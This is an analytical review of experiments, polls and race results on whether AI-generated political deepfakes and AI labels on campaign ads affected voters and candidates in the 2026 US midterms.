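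In *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security*, Amacher, Banner and colleagues (2026) ran a better test of detection at Utah Valley University. They asked 632 Americans how they would vote on a fictional housing assistance measure, then showed each of them a real or AI-generated video for or against it. They revealed that the video might be fake only afterwards. Of the people who had watched a deepfake, 16.4% identified it as fake and 58.7% thought it was real.

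Across both kinds of video, 19.3% of the guesses were "deepfake". If the groups were about equal in size, roughly 22% of the people who watched a real video called it a deepfake, a larger share than among those who watched an actual deepfake. The guesses were therefore no help in telling the two apart. People who called themselves extremely familiar with deepfakes did no better than those who said they were not at all familiar (40.5% and 41.9% correct).

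Those viewers were watching a stranger talk about housing, so they had little to compare the video with. A fake is easier to spot when it shows a well-known politician saying something out of character. According to *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026), Michael Hameleers and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam showed this in 2021 with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. Their American deepfake made Nancy Pelosi seem to sympathize with the rioters who had broken into the Capitol, and viewers found it far less believable than a genuine speech. The NRSC's fake James Talarico mostly read posts that the real Talarico had written, so implausible words would have been less of a clue.

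### Damage to the target

Viewers in the Hameleers experiment doubted the Pelosi video, but their opinion of her still fell. It fell most among people who had liked her, while those who already disliked her could not think much worse of her. Among Americans, seeing the video twice lowered opinions of her further but did not make it more believable. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Axios in 2026 that people who see a public figure do something bad "might still have negative emotions" even if they know the scene is synthetic.

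The damage had largely faded by the end of the week. Seeing a deepfake once in September would therefore probably have little effect on a vote in November. However, sponsors who buy television time repeat their ads for weeks, and the experiment did not test that much repetition.

Researchers disagree about whether a fake video does more harm than the same falsehood in writing.

- Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, found that people believed deepfakes about as much as false text or audio. They surveyed 5,724 people in the autumn of 2020, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*.
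- Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, tested fake scandals about sex, corruption and prejudice on 2,085 people. The videos caused substantial damage to reputations, and the text versions did not.
- *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) tested homemade deepfakes on 443 people. In some cases the deepfakes cut the intention to vote for the politician by up to 20%, but they did not consistently do more than text.

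Chance probably inflated the 20% figure, since it is the largest of several results from a small sample. According to PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*, it also measures agreement with the statement "I would vote for [politician] if I could". Agreeing with that statement is much easier than changing an actual vote.

The comparison with text matters for ads that use real quotations, such as the NRSC's deepfake of Chuck Schumer. If the printed words are as damaging as the video, the NRSC gained little from the deepfake except attention. An experiment could test this by showing some people the printed quotation and others the deepfake, but none of these studies did so with a politician's real words.

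Amacher and colleagues' data don't fully support their conclusion that deepfakes influence voters "just as effectively as real media". They looked at how far each participant's answer moved but ignored the direction, so someone who watched a video in favour of the measure and turned against it counted as influenced. Every participant also watched a video, so the researchers couldn't separate persuasion from ordinary changes in people's answers when asked the same question twice.

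### Whether disclaimers reduce the damage

Daniel Schiff, a Purdue University professor who studies deepfakes, told Reuters that research suggests disclaimers don't prevent false ads from persuading voters. The article does not identify the research, but a likely candidate is *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, January 2026).

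In the first two experiments, people watched a fictional local official named John Carter admit to taking a bribe. In the third, a vegan influencer confessed to eating meat. Some participants first read a warning that the video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake". Control groups in the first two experiments saw a version in which background noise hid the confession. The table shows how many people judged the person guilty because of the video.

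| Experiment | Participants | Deepfake, no warning | Deepfake, specific warning | Confession hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: bribe | 175 | – | 53.3% | 12.0% |
| 2: bribe | 275 | 86.5% | 47.1% | 10.4% |
| 3: eating meat | 223 | 87.5% | 56.0% | – |

Some of the people who ignored the warning may not have believed it. But 53.8% of the participants in the first experiment who agreed that the video was fake still used it to conclude that Carter was guilty.

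Schiff's summary is still a little too pessimistic. In the second experiment, participants rated guilt on a scale from −3 to 3. The average was 2.14 without a warning, 0.62 with one, and −0.29 when noise hid the confession, so the warning removed about 60% of the deepfake's effect.

In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in two larger experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain. A deepfake witness accused a fictional politician of a hit-and-run. A warning weakened the accusation's effect. It accounted for about 13% of the variation in guilt ratings in the first experiment and 6% in the second, after setting aside the other factors tested. In the second experiment, some participants also heard that the witness had fraud convictions. Together, the warning and the convictions only halved the accusation's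 effect.

The ads' effect on midterm voters could be larger or smaller than these results suggest. Participants knew nothing about John Carter except what the experiment told them, and some may have treated the video as part of the story, much as a film viewer judges a character guilty. Voters know other things about Talarico or Jon Ossoff and can weigh a fake against that knowledge. But Spearing and colleagues showed their warning alone on screen for at least five seconds before the video and told viewers that the content was "likely to be false". No midterm ad is known to have carried such a warning.

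In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans written arguments about public policies. The arguments moved opinions by almost 10 points on average whether or not a label attributed them to AI, according to PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages*. Disbelief in the labels can't explain this, because 94.6% of the people who saw an authorship label believed it, according to the paper's 2025 version. The finding applies more to AI-written text than to deepfakes, because an argument for a policy can be just as good if a machine wrote it, but a fabricated confession is worthless as evidence.

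Fact-checks shown after people have seen a fake video have had mixed results. Dan found that journalists' fact-checks reduced the damage from fake scandal videos. In the Hameleers experiment, fact-checks made people even less likely to believe the video but did not repair the politicians' reputations. Those viewers had mostly doubted the video already, so they may have learned little from the fact-check.

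### Costs to the sponsor

Scott Babwah Brennen's team at New York University tested the labels that Michigan and Florida require. About 1,000 people watched ads from fictional candidates for county commissions, according to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*. Each ad had the Michigan label, the Florida label or no label.

AI labels made the candidates who used AI seem less trustworthy and less appealing. The results for attack ads surprised Brennen most, as he explained in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024). Viewers rated the attacker and the target about equally when an ad had no label, but adding one lowered their opinion of the attacker without improving their opinion of the target. Sponsors therefore have a reason to leave the label off, since it could lose them support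 without helping the person in the deepfake.

Brennen called the effects "pretty small", partly because many viewers had not noticed the labels. The drop came only from people rating candidates of their own party or of no party, since they already had a low opinion of the other party's candidates. The effect could still matter to a campaign, because Brennen thinks ads do more to raise money and turn out supporters than to change votes, and supporters were among the people whom the labels put off.

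*AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*, in Campaigns & Elections, describes a similar test that the American Association of Political Consultants' foundation ran with a mock mayoral ad. Approval dropped sharply when an AI disclaimer appeared, even on a version made without AI. Larger type reduced trust, and many people missed the small type. Consultants have an interest in arguing against labelling rules, but Brennen's team also found a penalty.

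The ad in the foundation's study used AI to alter the voice and face of the candidate it promoted, not to impersonate an opponent. FiftyPlusOne therefore went beyond the evidence when it inferred from the study that an AI-generated ad such as the one with a singing Talarico might make voters more sceptical of the claims against him. Brennen's attack ads are more like the Talarico ad, and labels on them did not help the target.

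Voters don't seem to think less of a party when its candidates use AI deceptively. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2026) surveyed more than 7,600 Americans in 2024 across three studies. In the first, 68% of respondents said that using deepfakes to attack an opponent violated campaign norms. In the third, 4,451 Democrats, Republicans and independents either read about deceptive AI use by one party's candidates or read nothing. Reading about it did not lower Democrats', Republicans' or independents' ratings of the party responsible.

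This finding is compatible with Brennen's. His participants had never heard of the candidates, so a label could noticeably change their opinions, while most Americans made up their minds about the two main parties long ago. Jungherr and colleagues also used short written descriptions, which may provoke less anger than watching a deepfake. A well-known candidate such as Ken Paxton is probably more like the parties than like Brennen's unknown candidates, but neither study tested one.

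### Effects on trust in general

*Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (November 2026) states that deepfakes are more likely to erode trust in elections and the media than to change how people see one candidate. It appears to cite the study by Jungherr and colleagues for this, but that study's results are less clear. Reading about deceptive AI did not significantly change how fair participants thought elections were, but it made them feel less in control of their lives and raised support for a complete halt to AI development and use from 29% to 38%.

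There is better evidence that talk of deepfakes makes people doubt real videos. Clark and Lewandowsky also filmed a real actor playing John Carter. Without a warning, 89.7% of viewers judged Carter guilty because of that video. When the researchers falsely told another group that the video was a deepfake, the share was 65.8%. Even a general reminder that deepfakes exist lowered the average guilt rating for the real video from 2.18 to 1.49.

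Politicians can exploit this doubt by calling a genuine recording fake, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend. *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) found across several studies that politicians may gain support by falsely claiming that real scandals are fake. Nate Persily of Stanford told Axios that he considered such dismissals more dangerous than people being fooled. The midterm record contains no clear example. The closest is Bridget Brink's accusation in Michigan, but nobody established that the picture was genuine.

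### What the polls measure

In a Marist University poll of 2–4 March 2026, 85% of Americans thought that AI-generated political content would spread misinformation about the midterms, according to FiftyPlusOne's paraphrase of the question. Respondents could believe this without expecting the content to change anyone's vote, and without ever having seen an AI-generated campaign ad.

Similar fears of a surge in misleading AI content did not come true in the 2024 election. Six weeks before that vote, more than half of Americans were extremely or very concerned that AI would spread misleading information, according to Brookings. News coverage may help explain why people worry so much. Jungherr and colleagues examined 3,333 articles about AI in US elections and found that 64% discussed deceptive uses, while fewer than 9% discussed its use in campaign operations or voter outreach.

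Other polls asked about AI in general. In a Siena University and New York Times poll of registered voters on 11–15 May, 35% called AI mostly bad, 16% called it mostly good, and 45% chose neither. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll on 15–18 May, 10% said AI was having a positive impact on society. A voter who dislikes AI might resent the sponsor of a deepfake, or might still think less of the person it targets.

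### Race results

Talarico, whom several sponsors had imitated in their ads, beat Paxton on 3 November and became the first Democrat to win a Senate race in Texas since 1988. *James Talarico beats Ken Paxton in Texas Democratic breakthrough* (Radcliffe, 2026) reported that he had 60% of the vote in the election-night count.

| Race | Who used AI-generated ads or videos | Result | Another likely influence |
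|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio school board, November 2025 | Chris Boso and his allies | They lost | Disputes over the district's spending |
| New York City mayor, November 2025 | Andrew Cuomo | He lost | Zohran Mamdani had already beaten him in the primary |
| Kentucky's 4th District primary, May 2026 | Super PACs on both sides | Thomas Massie lost | Trump campaigned for Ed Gallrein |
| Texas Republican Senate runoff, May 2026 | Both sides | Paxton won | Trump's endorsement |
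| Los Angeles mayor, June 2026 | Spencer Pratt, who shared supporters' videos | He came third | He was running against the sitting mayor |
| Texas Senate, November 2026 | Paxton, the NRSC and outside groups | Paxton lost | Paxton's scandals |

The result in the last row does not show that the deepfakes failed or backfired. Talarico would still have won comfortably if they had cost him two points, and the result would have looked much the same if they had gained him two. Radcliffe attributes his win partly to moderate and college-educated Republicans who were uneasy about Paxton's scandals. According to *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough* (Cobler, 2026), the campaigns were also the most expensive in any Senate race, so voters saw a great many other ads.

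Comparing Talarico with other Democrats on the Texas ballot would not solve the problem, because Dan Patrick's football ad also used fakes of Vikki Goodwin and Gina Hinojosa. Sponsors also do not choose their races at random. A candidate who is already losing has less to fear from a backlash and may be more willing to try a deepfake, so AI-generated ads could coincide with defeats they did not cause. The same problems apply to the Senate race in Georgia and the race for governor of New York. To measure the effect, a sponsor would have to show an ad in some randomly chosen areas and withhold it from others.

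### Assessments after the election

Three weeks after the vote, NPR concluded that AI-generated political ads "didn't sway voters" but are "probably not going anywhere" (Javaid, 2026). The article followed what Javaid called "bruising" losses in the midterms. Republican strategists told her that campaigns were still learning how to use AI in ads and had much left to try.

Republicans had paid for about nine-tenths of the known advertising, so their defeats show that AI-generated ads could not reliably win elections. The ads may still have swayed some voters, and the Republicans might have lost by more without them. The strategists' explanation treats the defeats as a reason to experiment further, which suits people who sell campaign services. NPR's *Postmortem of AI ads* (Javaid, 2026) reported that data that AI companies gathered during the campaign would help to aim future ads at very specific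 audiences.

People who thought the ads were harmful mostly worried about effects other than who won. Travis Ridout of the Wesleyan Media Project told Rogelberg two weeks before the election that candidates might have to spend their time fighting misinformation instead of explaining their platforms, and that voters might decide "I'm not going to believe anything". A candidate can win and still lose time this way, as Talarico did when interviewers asked him about Paxton's ad. There is much less evidence so far that the ads make voters give up on facts.

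*Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* also mentions a mayoral candidate in Louisiana who named a deepfake ad as one reason for losing an earlier election. Losing candidates have an obvious motive to blame such ads, and winners have a motive to deny that their own ads made a difference.

Sponsors may also have had goals other than winning votes. FiftyPlusOne speculated that campaigns make these videos to spread among influencers who already support the candidate, which can bring in followers and donations. None of the experiments or post-election assessments examined fundraising records, so they don't show whether Pratt's videos raised money.
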